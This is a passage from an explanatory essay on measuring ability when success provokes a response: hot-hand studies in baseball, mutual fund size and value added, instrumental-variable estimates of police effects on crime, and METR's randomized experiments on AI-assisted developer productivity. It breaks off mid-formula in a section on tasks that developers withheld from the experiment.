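Green and Zwiebel concluded that teams judge the size of the hot hand about correctly but overreact to a batter's last five attempts. In *Hot Boy Summer?*, an undergraduate thesis on how managers use recent form, Hood (2022) takes this to mean that pitchers walk hot batters too often.

Careful pitching distorts the statistics in different directions. A walk counts as a success in on-base percentage, so pitchers who avoid a hot batter raise his percentage, and some of the gap of 25 to 30 thousandths may reflect their caution rather than better hitting. Batting average, the share of at-bats that end in a hit, excludes walks, but a batter who sees fewer good pitches will probably get fewer hits in his remaining at-bats, which would hide part of his form. Careful pitching probably lowers home runs per at-bat in the same way, so the rise in home runs is better evidence of a real hot hand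 than the rise in times on base.

### How much of the effect is form

Recent results can predict the next one even if a player's ability never changes. A season's batting record is a noisy measure of ability because it contains a lot of luck. In Green and Zwiebel's regressions, a batter whose hit rate was ten points higher over the rest of the season was less than four points more likely to get a hit in the next at-bat. The last 25 or 40 attempts therefore add information about the batter's usual ability, and a regression will count some of that information as evidence of a hot streak.

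In one check, they gave each batter with at least 2,500 attempts a constant estimated from all his seasons, a steadier baseline. The effects on home runs, strikeouts, walks and times on base remained. The effect on hits fell to 0.05 points for each ten points of recent form, too small to distinguish from zero. Such a constant biases the estimate slightly downward, as it does in basketball, so the true figure may be a little higher.

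A bibliography of baseball research on Retrosheet's website collects other criticisms. The stadium control may reflect the strength of the home team's hitters as well as the stadium. The regressions also leave out the umpire and weather, which consecutive at-bats often share. Green and Zwiebel attributed about half of the measured effect to learning, meaning improvement that lasts, and the baseball analyst Mitchel Lichtman objected that lasting improvement is not a streak. He is right about what "streak" means, but the distinction matters less for judging success rates, because a rise in ability affects them whether it lasts a week or a career.

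Lichtman ran his own test on the 2000 to 2014 seasons. He looked at the sixth plate appearance after each run of 25, so that it usually fell in a different game, and projected each batter's ability from the three previous years. He found a small hot effect and a slightly larger cold one for walks, home runs and times on base, and almost no effect for batting average. He suggested that part of the pattern might arise because pitchers and batters changed strategy, and that some cold batters were playing hurt.

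The choice of baseline can determine whether hot batters appear to stay hot or cool off. For FanGraphs' *The Enigma*, the baseball writer Ben Clemens looked at 20-game spells from 2021 to 2024 and called a batter hot if he was well above his average for that season. Only 8.9% of hot spells led straight into another hot spell, compared with 18.2% of all spells, so hot batters appeared to cool off sharply. But the season average included the streak, so a batter who was hot for 20 games and still had a modest average must have done worse in his other games, which included the next 20. When Clemens used the previous year's record as the baseline, 24.8% of hot spells led into another, compared with 21.7% of all spells.

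His corrected effect was about 0.003 in weighted on-base average, a statistic that gives more credit for more valuable hits. He called it real but minimal. Some of even that small effect may reflect players who had improved since the year before. He got similar results using a baseline from the same season with both spells removed.

Together these studies support a hot hand in baseball, but a much smaller one than most fans imagine. The larger estimates come from Green and Zwiebel's data on consecutive attempts. The smaller ones come from tests that leave a gap or look at the following 20 games, by which time the effect may have partly faded.

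### The objection from earlier baseball studies

Before Green and Zwiebel's paper was published in a journal, Guy Molyneux had used baseball to argue the opposite. In a 2017 post on Gelman's blog, he wrote that attempts to find a hot hand in baseball had "invariably failed". He pointed out that baseball players cannot choose harder tasks when they feel hot, and that their opponents can hardly shift resources toward them. He argued that if there was no hot hand even in baseball, defenders could not be the reason nobody saw one in basketball. He added that no one had shown that basketball defenses respond strongly enough to cancel a hot hand, and that believers in the hot hand should have to demonstrate this rather than assume it.

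"Invariably" was too strong. FanGraphs lists a 1993 paper by Christian Albright that found limited evidence of streakiness, and *The Book*, a well-known work of baseball analysis that found hot streaks persist slightly. *Hitting Streaks Don't Obey Your Rules* (2009) found more long hitting streaks than players' game-by-game records would produce by chance, but left open whether the batters were hot or had changed their approach to keep a streak alive. Green and Zwiebel's working paper had also been circulating since 2014.

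Joshua Miller, whose work with Adam Sanjurjo exposed the counting bias in the original basketball study, replied to Molyneux in the comments. He argued that the usual tests on game data are too weak to settle the question, because in simulations they can miss hot spells that are large and frequent. If so, failing to find the effect is poor evidence that it is absent. Green and Zwiebel likewise blamed earlier null results partly on a shortage of data.

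Molyneux's second point holds up better. Finding a hot hand in baseball doesn't show that basketball defenses hide one of similar size. The camera data point to a small hidden effect. An earlier version of Green and Zwiebel's paper, *Hot Hand Fallacy*, says that the missing hot hand in basketball should be read as an efficient adjustment by opponents, not a mistake by fans. The baseball results allow that reading but don't establish it.

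The two sports are hard to compare because they differ in much more than the defense's freedom to move. A basketball player decides when to shoot, while a batter has to wait his turn. The baseball study measured form over about a week, while the basketball studies measured it over minutes. The baseball study also had far more data than the 1985 study. Gelman also pointed out that a batter can face different pitches each time he bats, so his task is less uniform than a shooter's. Any of these differences could make a hot hand easier or harder to detect.

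A pitcher's fastball speed is a measure of form that batters cannot affect. FanGraphs cites work by Rob Arthur and Greg Matthews, who found that pitchers have hot streaks in it, though speed is only part of pitching well.

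## Mutual funds, where success brings more money to invest

When a fund manager does well, her job gets harder because clients send her more money, not because opponents tighten their defense. A mutual fund pools the savings of many investors, and in an active fund a manager picks what to buy. Researchers usually judge her by *excess return*, the fund's return minus the return of a benchmark, which is a passive portfolio of similar risk that investors could hold without picking anything.

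By that measure, most managers look ordinary. Since a 1968 paper by Michael Jensen, researchers have found little evidence that active funds beat their benchmarks on average, and a fund's excess return in one period poorly predicts its excess return in the next. Many economists concluded that the good years were luck, which would mean that many investors are paying managers for nothing. Yet investors put large sums into funds that have just done well, and fund managers are among the best-paid people in society.

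### How inflows use up a manager's edge

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, showed that the same pattern could arise with skilled managers and sensible investors. In their model, what investors in a fund earn over the benchmark is

excess return to investors = R − C(q)/q − f

Here R is what the manager's picks earn above the benchmark, before costs, q is the amount of money in the fund, C(q) is the cost of investing it, and f is the fee. The average of R is the manager's ability, and departures from that average are luck. The cost per dollar, C(q)/q, rises as the fund grows, because large trades push prices against the fund and the manager runs short of good ideas.

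Nobody knows the manager's ability at the start, including the manager. After a good year, investors raise their estimate of it, though by less than the year's result, since some of that was probably luck. They now expect the fund to earn them an excess return at its current size, so they put in more money, which raises the cost per dollar. The inflow stops when the expected excess return to investors is zero, meaning they expect no more from this fund than from an index fund (a passive fund that tracks a market), even if the manager is excellent. A bad year works the same way in reverse.

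In this model, excess returns disappear because investors chase them. Investors' expected return doesn't depend on skill at all, which amounts to a response ratio of 1.

Suppose investors expect a new fund's manager to earn 6.5% a year over the benchmark, before costs, and her picks do ten percentage points better than that in the first year. With Berk and Green's parameters, investors raise their estimate of her ability by only about 0.8 points, to 7.3%. But fund size in the model grows with the square of estimated ability, so the fund grows by about 27%. The same surprise in the tenth year would add about 15%, because investors would already have a long record to judge her by.

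The 6.5% comes from fitting the model to data on fund survival and on how strongly money follows returns. The fit also implies that about 80% of managers can beat their fees on at least the first dollar they invest. Berk and Green matched the curves by eye, and the 80% is only as reliable as the model. Because the model assumes investors are rational and infers the skill that would explain their behavior, the 80% can't be evidence that they are rational.

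### Counting dollars as well as percentages

Suppose a manager beats the benchmark by 2% a year on $100 million, earning an extra $2 million. Investors notice, the fund grows to $1 billion, and the margin over the benchmark shrinks to 0.3%, or $3 million a year. The percentage margin has fallen by 85%, while the amount the manager takes out of the market has risen by half.

If the edge falls in a straight line as the fund grows, those two points also fix what she would earn at other sizes.

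| Money she invests in her own picks | Excess return before fees | Earned per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.0% | $2.0 million |
| $580 million | 1.1% | $6.3 million |
| $1 billion | 0.3% | $3.0 million |

She earns the most when she invests about $580 million in her own picks. Each dollar beyond that reduces earnings on the rest of the portfolio by more than it adds, so a sensible manager with $1 billion would put $580 million into her own picks and the remainder into an index.

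In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2014), Berk and van Binsbergen use this reasoning to argue that the rate is a bad measure of skill even before fees. Investors keep adding money until the excess return before fees equals the fee. Our manager's fund settles at about $630 million if she charges 1% and about $1.27 billion if she charges 0.5%. She earns $6.3 million either way, with the same picks, but her rate is half as high at the lower fee.

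They propose measuring *value added* instead:

value added = fund size × (return before fees − benchmark return)

A fund's value added equals the fees it collects plus its investors' gains over the benchmark, or minus their losses. A manager with no skill can still collect fees, but her investors lose the same amount relative to the benchmark, so her value added is zero.

Their example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years he beat the benchmark by 2% a month on about $40 million, and in his last five by 0.2% a month on assets that grew to over $10 billion. The value he added in dollars rose from under $1 million a month to over $20 million, though someone looking only at the percentages might think his early luck had run out.

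Berk and van Binsbergen applied the measure to 5,974 stock funds from 1977 to 2011, comparing each with the mix of Vanguard index funds that best matched it. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year in 2000 dollars when funds are weighted by how long they lasted, or about half that when they are weighted equally. Funds at the 99th percentile added about $94 million a year, while the median fund lost about $240,000, and only 43% of funds added value. The average is positive because the better managers control most of the money.

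To see whether these differences last, they ranked funds into ten groups by the strength of the evidence that their past value added was positive, then followed the groups for three to ten years. The top group beat the bottom one in 54% to 62% of months, depending on the horizon, though at nine and ten years this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. At every horizon, the top group landed in the better half more often than chance would explain.

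About 40% of the average value added comes from offering investors a diversified portfolio, which an index fund also does. Without that part, the average is still clearly positive, but the top group's lead over the bottom one is no longer significant at four of the eight horizons, including nine and ten years. The evidence that skill persists for a decade is therefore weaker for stock picking and market timing than for value added as a whole.

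### Whether size really lowers returns

All of this depends on returns falling as funds grow. Comparing large funds with small ones can't show whether they do, because better managers attract more money, and their skill can hide any drop in returns caused by size. Following one fund over time can exaggerate the drop, because a fund that grows after a lucky streak will usually do worse afterwards, whether or not its size has anything to do with it.

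Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021), in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided both problems by comparing funds just above and just below a ratings cutoff. The research firm Morningstar awards funds up to five stars for their risk-adjusted returns, so two funds with nearly identical records can receive different ratings. Funds that just make five stars receive about 6% more new money over the next two years than those that just miss, which lets the cutoff serve as an instrument for fund size. The extra money had no detectable effect on the returns of stock or bond funds. Reuter and Zitzewitz judge their estimates precise enough to rule out an effect large enough to explain why performance doesn't persist. They favor the older view that past returns are at best a noisy sign of skill.

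This is the best evidence against Berk and Green's explanation, but it comes from an increase in money of only about 6%. In their model, that increase would lower an excess return of 1% before fees to about 0.94%. The funds that matter most to their argument grow to several times their original size, and applying the result to them assumes that growth doesn't reduce returns more sharply as funds get larger. An average over many funds could also miss a strong effect in the minority whose good ideas are hard to scale.

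There does seem to be such a minority. In *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Barras, Gagliardini and Scaillet estimated each US stock fund's excess return on its first dollar, and how fast that return fells as the fund grows, using data from 1975 to 2019. The first-dollar return was positive for 83% of funds and averaged 3% a year across all funds. A typical swing in a fund's size (one standard deviation) lowered its return by 1.3 percentage points a year. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.78, so the managers with the best ideas tended to see their returns fall fastest as their funds grew. Studies that assume size lowers every fund's return at the same rate can easily get a weak or unstable answer.

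After correcting for estimation noise, Barras and colleagues also found that 60% of funds add value, compared with 48% before the correction. Of the other 40%, more than half had profitable ideas but had grown too large for them. On average, funds added $1.9 million a year over their whole lives and $5.4 million a year in the last tenth of their lives, about half of what they could have earned at the ideal size. The calculation treats each fund's skill as constant, so the rise reflects changes in how much money the funds had rather than improvement by managers.

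The most recent work mostly supports a cost of size without ending the argument. Spais and Kourogenis (2025), in *Scale Constrains on Value Creation in the Mutual fund industry*, split value added into two parts:

average value added = average excess return × average size + covariance of the two

In the example of the growing fund, the average edge is 1.15% and the average size is $550 million. Multiplying them gives $6.3 million a year, but the fund actually adds an average of $2.5 million. The $3.8 million shortfall comes from the covariance between edge and size, which is negative because the edge was large when the fund was small. Luck followed by inflows can also produce a negative covariance, so Spais and Kourogenis compared 2,331 US funds with simulated ones in which money still followed good returns but size did not affect later returns. The real funds added less value than the simulated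 ones. The gap was largest among the most skilled managers and largely disappeared among those who destroyed value.

Their review of earlier work finds careful studies that disagree about whether a fund's size hurts its performance. McLemore (2019), who found that it does, studied fund mergers and concluded that the acquiring fund did worse afterwards because it was bigger. In 2015, Lubos Pastor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor found no significant effect from an individual fund's size, but did find that all funds do worse as the whole industry grows. According to Chicago Booth's *In Active Mutual Funds, Bigger Still Isn't Better*, they have since joined Min Zhu, who had corrected their method, in arguing that larger funds do underperform.

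In private equity, where funds buy whole companies, the effect looks much larger. *Does Fund Size Affect Private Equity Performance?* (Bhardwaj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used gifts to universities as an instrument for fund size, since a university with more money invests more with managers it already knows. A fund that was 1% larger returned 0.1 percentage points less per year, because it made bigger deals, which did worse. Private equity managers have fewer ways to invest extra money than someone buying shares in large listed companies, so the figure probably doesn't apply to mutual funds.

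### Which benchmark, and how well investors choose

The choice of benchmark affects estimates of investors' performance more than estimates of average value added. The standard alternative to Vanguard's funds is the four-factor model, which compares a fund with portfolios that capture the returns on the whole market, small companies, cheap stocks and recent winners. Using this model hardly changes average value added, but the average dollar in an active fund then trails its benchmark by about 0.7% a year after fees, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.1% using Vanguard's funds.

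Berk and van Binsbergen object that the factor portfolios ignore trading costs and include strategies that ordinary investors couldn't buy at the time. Index funds for small and cheap stocks arrived around 1990, so a manager who bought cheap stocks in 1980 may deserve credit for the idea. That is fair, but it also means that a manager who followed a broad style that happened to do well can appear skilled when measured by value added.

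The benchmark also affects whether investors seem to respond as strongly as the model requires. Measured against Vanguard's funds, excess returns after fees show almost no persistence, as Berk and Green predict. When returns are adjusted for the four factors instead, the best funds keep beating the worst, which suggests that too little money has gone to the best. Berk and van Binsbergen reply that investors don't measure risk that way.

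In *The Mismatch Between Mutual Fund Scale and Skill*, Song (2020) finds that many investors mistake the returns on common factors for talent, and that the funds they favor grow until they significantly underperform. This growth pushes the success rate down further than skill alone would justify, as when a basketball defense closes in on a player who has merely been lucky. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, Farnsworth (2025) finds that Berk and Green's model mishandles changes in a fund's size that come from its investment returns.

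### How much of value added is just size

Value added multiplies a fund's excess return before fees by its size, so it favors big funds. *Marketing Mutual Funds* (Roussanov, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) estimates that marketing matters nearly as much to fund size as performance and fees. Marketing can therefore turn a small edge into a large dollar figure, although, as Berk and van Binsbergen point out, it can't create value added without skill, because an unskilled manager's excess return before fees is zero or worse at any size. Fund size also changes slowly, so value added could persist partly because big funds stay big, as Spais and Kourogenis note. The excess return before fees explains only 5% of the variation in value added among funds. Berk and van Binsbergen take this as proof that that return is a poor guide to skill, but the same result would appear if value added mostly tracked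 size.

Their evidence that investors can recognize skill has the same weakness. Ranking funds by total fees predicted future value added slightly better than ranking them by past value added did, but total fees depend mainly on fund size, which is also a component of value added.

The closest measure of capability, in the sense of success at a stated difficulty, is the excess return a manager would earn on a fixed sum, such as the first dollar in Barras and colleagues' estimates. Value added also depends on what a manager trades, so two managers with the same first-dollar return can differ greatly in value added if one trades small, illiquid companies and the other trades large ones. When success increases the scale of a task, it makes sense to report total output at the new scale alongside the rate, and to estimate the rate at a common scale before comparing ability. Fund managers are an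 easy case because a dollar earned on a large fund is worth the same as a dollar earned on a small one.

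## Police numbers and crime, where the response runs both ways

Areas with more police tend to have more crime. Across the 42 police force areas of England and Wales in 2005–06, an area with 10% more officers per resident had about 8% more recorded crime (Draca, Machin and Witt, *Panic on the Streets of London*, 2008). *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) cites a 1988 survey in which 18 of 22 studies found either no relationship between police and crime or a positive one.

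Governments hire more police when crime rises and send them where it is worst, so police numbers are partly a result of crime. Few people conclude that police cause crime. Police end up with the hardest cases, as open surgery did with large kidney stones. Basketball researchers could use cameras to measure how hard each shot was, but nobody can observe how much crime a neighborhood would have had without its police. Economists have mostly looked for instruments, which are variables that affect crime only by changing police numbers.

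### Two equations

A simple model has one equation for each direction of influence:

crime = −b × police + u

police = g × crime + v

Here b is how much an extra unit of police reduces crime, and g is how strongly the government responds to crime. Everything else that affects crime, such as unemployment, goes into u, and everything else that affects police numbers, such as the city's budget, goes into v. All four variables are departures from their averages, and u and v are unrelated. Crime and police numbers each help to determine the other, a problem economists call *simultaneity*.

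Solving the two equations together gives

crime = (u − b × v) / (1 + b × g)

police = (g × u + v) / (1 + b × g)

When u rises, crime and police rise together. When v rises, police numbers go up and crime goes down. A simple regression of crime on police mixes the two patterns. Its slope is the covariance of crime and police divided by the variance of police:

slope = (g × var(u) − b × var(v)) / (g² × var(u) + var(v))

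With b = 0.5, g = 1 and equal variances, the regression slope is (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 1) = +0.25. Crime appears to rise with police, even though each unit of police lowers crime by 0.5.

Suppose that part of v comes from an instrument, z, which adds police for reasons unrelated to u. One unit of z raises police by 1 / (1 + b × g), or 0.67. The increase is less than one because crime falls and the government then cuts some police. Crime falls by b / (1 + b × g), or 0.33. Dividing the change in crime by the change in police gives −0.5, which is −b. The term 1 + b × g cancels, so the researcher doesn't need to know how strongly the government responds to crime.

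### When the response works perfectly

People often explain the extreme case with a thermostat. On cold days the furnace burns more gas to keep the rooms at 20°C. Someone who compared gas use with room temperature would find no relationship and might decide that gas does not heat the house. The weather would also seem to have no effect indoors.

In the police case, u has a part that officials can foresee and a part that they can't. If officials always hire just enough officers to cancel the foreseeable part, only the unforeseeable part is left in the crime figures. That part is unrelated to police numbers, so the correlation between police numbers and crime is zero, however effective each officer is. The response ratio here is 1, because officials make crime harder as fast as the pressure to commit it grows.

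Officials who react only to crime itself can't reach that point, however strongly they react. In the two-equation example, raising g from 1 to 10 lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.09 but raises the correlation from 0.32 to 0.85. Crime varies only a quarter as much as before, and police numbers follow most of the variation that remains. The slope can also be zero by coincidence, as it is when g = 0.5 and the two directions of influence cancel.

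An instrument still works with a perfect thermostat. If a fault makes the furnace burn extra gas, the rooms get warmer.

### Election years

The best-known early instrument for police numbers was the timing of elections. Mayors and governors like to look tough on crime before a vote. Steven Levitt reports in NBER's *The Economics of Crime and the Criminal Justice System* that police forces in large US cities grew by an average of 2% in mayoral election years, 2.1% in gubernatorial election years, and not at all in other years. In a 1995 working paper, Levitt called elections "ideal instruments" because he saw little reason for them to affect crime in other ways once he controlled for other public spending.

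Levitt (1997), in *Using Electoral Cycles in Police Hiring to Estimate the Effect of Police*, applied the idea to 59 cities from 1970 to 1992. He predicted each city's police growth from its elections, then tested whether crime fell after the predicted growth. For violent crime he estimated an *elasticity* of −1.39, meaning that a 1% increase in police reduced violent crime by about 1.39%. The estimate for property crime was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

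The violent-crime result depended on a programming error, which McCrary reported in a 2002 comment and reprinted in *Are Big Cities More Dangerous?* (2019). Levitt meant to give the most weight to crimes whose numbers are steady from year to year, but his program gave the most weight to the erratic ones. Murder, the most erratic, had an estimated elasticity of −3.05, which would mean that 10% more police cut murders by 30%. With the correct weights, the elasticity was −0.79 for violent crime (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 0.4) and zero for property crime.

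A careful reader could have found the mistake in the published tables. Rare crimes should have had the largest standard errors in both the simple and the election-based regressions, but they had the smallest in Levitt's election-based results.

Correcting the program did not fix a deeper problem. Elections explain only about 2% of the variation in police growth, which makes them what statisticians call a *weak* instrument. The estimate divides the change in crime by the change in police, so when the change in police is small, a little noise in the crime figures can change the estimate a lot. A weak instrument also biases the estimate toward the slope of the simple regression, which the instrument was meant to avoid. McCrary collected new mayoral election dates that predicted hiring slightly better, but his estimates became less precise.

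A weak instrument also magnifies the bias from any effect it has on crime other than through police numbers. The error equals this direct effect divided by the instrument's effect on police numbers. Suppose the true elasticity is −0.5, and judges give longer sentences before elections, which lowers crime by 1%. If elections raise police numbers by 2%, the estimate is −1.0, twice the true value. If they raised police numbers by 30%, the estimate would be −0.53. Di Tella and Schargrodsky think such direct effects are plausible, because elections may affect judges and prosecutors, how hard the police work, and how they record crime.

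In his 2002 reply, Levitt acknowledged that elections might provide only suggestive evidence and tried a different instrument, the number of firefighters a city employs. The results still suggested that police reduce crime. But a city that can afford more firefighters may also spend more on other things that affect crime.

### Police moved by terrorist attacks

Terrorist attacks can move far more police than elections do. In July 1994, a bomb destroyed the main Jewish center in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later, the government began guarding every Jewish and Muslim institution in the country 24 hours a day. The location of these buildings, rather than the local crime rate, determined where the guards went.

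Di Tella and Schargrodsky collected police reports of car thefts on 876 city blocks, 37 of which contained a guarded building. They used *difference-in-differences*, comparing the change in thefts on guarded blocks with the change on blocks further away. Thefts on guarded blocks fell by 75% relative to blocks more than two blocks from a guarded building. They found no reduction even one block away.

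Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in a reanalysis also called *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, objected that the government had also banned parking near likely targets, which would reduce car thefts there even without guards. Di Tella and Schargrodsky had estimated that the ban covered only a small share of the parking space, but Donohue and colleagues found little evidence to confirm this. Thieves may also have moved to nearby blocks that were used for comparison, and the added thefts there would make the guards look more effective.

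To check whether crime had moved to nearby blocks, Donohue and colleagues separated blocks within three blocks of a guarded building from those further away. They matched blocks by neighborhood and by thefts before the attack, since the three neighborhoods had started with very different theft rates. Thefts rose on the nearby blocks relative to the guarded ones, while guarded and distant blocks showed no detectable difference. One would expect this pattern if the guards mostly moved crime rather than preventing it. But 37 guarded blocks are too few to rule out a real reduction, and Donohue and colleagues say the data don't support firm conclusions.

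Jonathan Klick and Alex Tabarrok used changes in the official terror alert level to study the effect of police on crime in Washington. Police added extra shifts when the alert was high, and Tabarrok reported in Marginal Revolution's *The Effect of Police on Crime* (2003) that crime fell a lot on those days. But they had no data on how many more officers were on the streets, so they could not estimate the effect per officer.

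Draca and colleagues studied London after the bombings of July 7, 2005, when police sharply increased patrols in five central boroughs for six weeks. Police hours per resident rose by 34.6% there relative to the rest of the city, and crime fell by 11.1%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an elasticity of −0.32. In contrast, a simple regression across boroughs gave a large positive estimate. The extra hours came mostly from overtime, so the outer boroughs kept their normal cover and remained a fair comparison.

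The bombings could also have lowered crime by closing Underground stations, keeping tourists away and making commuters more watchful. Draca and colleagues point out that crime fell in each of the six weeks of extra patrols, a pattern that appeared at no other time in the year. Thefts, robberies and violence fell, but burglary and vandalism, which street patrols are less likely to prevent, did not. The timing is the stronger evidence for the patrols' effect, because a shortage of tourists would reduce street theft too. The estimated fall in crime halves when the analysis allows each borough its own trend, which is a reason for caution. The published version, Draca, Machin and Witt (2011), gives an elasticity of −0.3 to −0.4.

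### Grants to hire officers

Federal hiring grants may be a better guide to the effects of permanent hiring than six weeks of heavy patrols. In the 1990s, the US government began paying most of the salaries of new local officers. William Evans and Emily Owens found that cities added 0.7 officers for each one the government funded, and that robberies, assaults, burglaries and car thefts fell. But if officials sent the grants where crime was worst, the grants were a response to crime and not a valid instrument for measuring the effect of police on it.

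The 2009 economic stimulus helped separate the effect of police on crime from the effect of crime on police hiring. It raised the COPS hiring program's budget from less than $20 million to $1 billion, and officials scored each application and funded those above a cutoff. Mello (2018), in *More COPS, Less Crime*, compared 4,327 cities and towns. Relative to places below the cutoff, those above it saw police numbers rise by 3.2% and the estimated cost of crime to victims fall by 3.5%. The scores depended partly on local crime, but comparing only cities very close to the cutoff gave almost the same result, with less precision.

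Mello's elasticity for the cost of crime is −1.17, which is large compared with most other estimates, perhaps partly because of which cities the grants affected. The elasticity was about −0.7 where unemployment had risen least in the recession and −1.4 where it had risen most, and Mello suggests that the hardest-hit cities had been left with too few officers. Using the grants as an instrument measures the effect only in cities where they changed police numbers, so a city that already has plenty of officers could expect a smaller benefit from adding one more.

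Philip Cook and colleagues studied the same grants, comparing cities at the cutoff itself, and found elasticities of −4.4 for violent crime and −1.7 for property crime. Those numbers are hard to take literally because police numbers had risen by only 2.1%, so small errors in the crime figures change the ratio a lot.

### When the police counts are wrong

Errors in the police counts, rather than simultaneity, may explain some of the older null results. According to FBI data, New York had 37,240 officers in 2002, 28,614 in 2003 and 35,513 in 2004. The police department's own records give 36,700 for 2003, so the apparent loss of nearly a quarter of the force was an error in the FBI data.

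To see how common such errors are, Aaron Chalfin and McCrary compared the FBI's figures with a separate Census Bureau survey for 242 cities from 1960 to 2010. The two sources agreed almost perfectly on the size of each force but not on its annual growth, which most studies of police and crime use. When one source showed growth ten percentage points faster, the other showed it only about two points faster.

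Random errors like these push the estimated effect toward zero, because many of the recorded changes in police numbers never happened. Chalfin and McCrary corrected for this by using each count as an instrument for the other, which works if the errors in the two are unrelated. The estimated elasticity went from −0.12 to −0.34 for violent crime, from −0.20 to −0.67 for murder, and from −0.06 to −0.17 for property crime.

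However, a second count doesn't correct for simultaneity, because it also includes the officers the city hired in response to crime. In the two-equation example, this method would give +0.25, the same wrong answer. Chalfin and McCrary reply that cities find it hard to hire ahead of a crime wave, and that controlling for the local economy, population and crack cocaine barely changes their results. If hiring still responds to crime after these controls, the true reduction in crime from adding police is larger than they estimate.

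*Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many homicides each additional officer prevents a year. The estimate is about 0.06 based on hiring grants and about 0.1 based on a second count of officers, or one life saved a year for every 10 to 17 officers. Simultaneity should have made the second-count estimate smaller than the grant estimate, but it was larger. The comparison therefore shows no sign of simultaneity, although the grant estimate is imprecise.

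The elasticities below come from different periods and kinds of policing.

| What changed police numbers, or corrected them | Places | Elasticity of crime |
|---|---|---|
| Elections, with correct weights | 59 US cities, 1970–1992 | Violent −0.79, property 0.00 (neither distinguishable from zero) |
| Redeployment after bombings | London, 2005 | All crime −0.3 to −0.4 |
| A second count of officers | 242 US cities, 1960–2010 | Violent −0.34, property −0.17 |
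| Hiring grants with a cutoff | 4,327 US cities and towns, 2004–2014 | Violent about −1.3, property about −0.8 |

Police do seem to reduce crime, and −0.3 is a reasonable guess at the elasticity for a typical change in police numbers. The evidence for larger effects comes mainly from cities that were short of money.

### What an instrument for adversaries' effort would need

Testing a system against opponents raises the same problem, because opponents may try hardest against the systems that do best. A simple comparison could then suggest that opponents' effort improves a system's results. An instrument would have to change that effort for reasons unrelated to the system's results. It could be a budget fixed long in advance, a public holiday, or a lottery that assigns opponents to systems.

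The police studies suggest some conditions for estimating how opponents' effort affects a system's results. The change in effort has to be large and measured, because the estimate divides the change in results by it. It shouldn't coincide with a new version of the system or a new definition of success, which would affect the results directly, as the parking ban may have done in Buenos Aires. And if opponents who leave one system attack the system used for comparison, the difference between the two will exaggerate the effect of their effort.

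With a good instrument, researchers could convert effort into difficulty. Suppose they find that each doubling of opponents' effort lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5. If the system's success rate stays flat for a year while its opponents quadruple their effort, its ability has risen by 1.0 in log-odds. This assumes that all effort is equally effective. If the instrument is a holiday, it might keep only casual opponents away, and an extra hour from a determined opponent could make the system's task much harder than the estimate implies.

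## Developers and users who choose which tasks to give AI

Economists who study police have to wait for an event such as an election or a bombing to move officers for reasons unrelated to crime. Researchers who study AI tools can instead toss a coin for each task to decide whether someone may use AI on it. Because the toss doesn't depend on a task's difficulty, the two groups of tasks will be about equally hard if there are enough of them. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, ran such an experiment in early 2025.

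Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 programmers to list bugs they planned to fix and features they planned to add in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the programmers forecast how long it would take them with and without AI before a coin flip decided whether they could use it.

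Listing the tasks before the coin toss matters because AI can change what people count as output. A developer with AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one job into three. With the list already set, researchers can simply compare how long the tasks took. They also adjusted for difficulty using the forecasts, which the coin toss could not affect.

Across 246 tasks of about two hours each, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. The researchers did not claim that the result would hold for later models or other kinds of programming.

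### Tasks that never reached the coin toss

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but called them an unreliable signal.

| | Developers | Hourly pay | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
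|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that these data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because random assignment would bar them from using it on half of their tasks. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

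METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It attributes most of the withholding of tasks to developers' higher expectations of AI, but thinks the lower pay contributed. Comparing the two experiments can't separate these causes, since both changed at once. If METR had paid some randomly chosen developers more, any extra tasks they submitted would have given some idea of what the others were withholding.

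### A fair coin and the wrong tasks

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand. AI cuts six of them to 1.8 hours each and the other four to half an hour each. The whole list takes 20 hours by hand and 12.8 with AI, a saving of 36%. But the developer is unwilling to do the last four by hand, so submits only the first six to an experiment. AI saves 10% on those, and the experiment will correctly find this if it has enough tasks.

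A year later, a better model can do eight of the ten tasks in half an hour, and the developer withholds all eight.

| | Tasks AI cuts to 1.8 hours | Tasks AI cuts to half an hour | Saving on all ten tasks | Saving on submitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 6 | 4 | 36% | 10% |
| Year two | 2 | 8 | 62% | 10% |

The measured saving is still 10%, although AI now saves far more time. Randomization makes the submitted tasks done with AI similar to those done without it, but the submitted tasks can still differ from the withheld ones. Collecting more submitted tasks only makes the 10% estimate more precise.

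The saving on all of a developer's work is

s × (saving on submitted tasks) + (1 − s) × (saving on withheld tasks)

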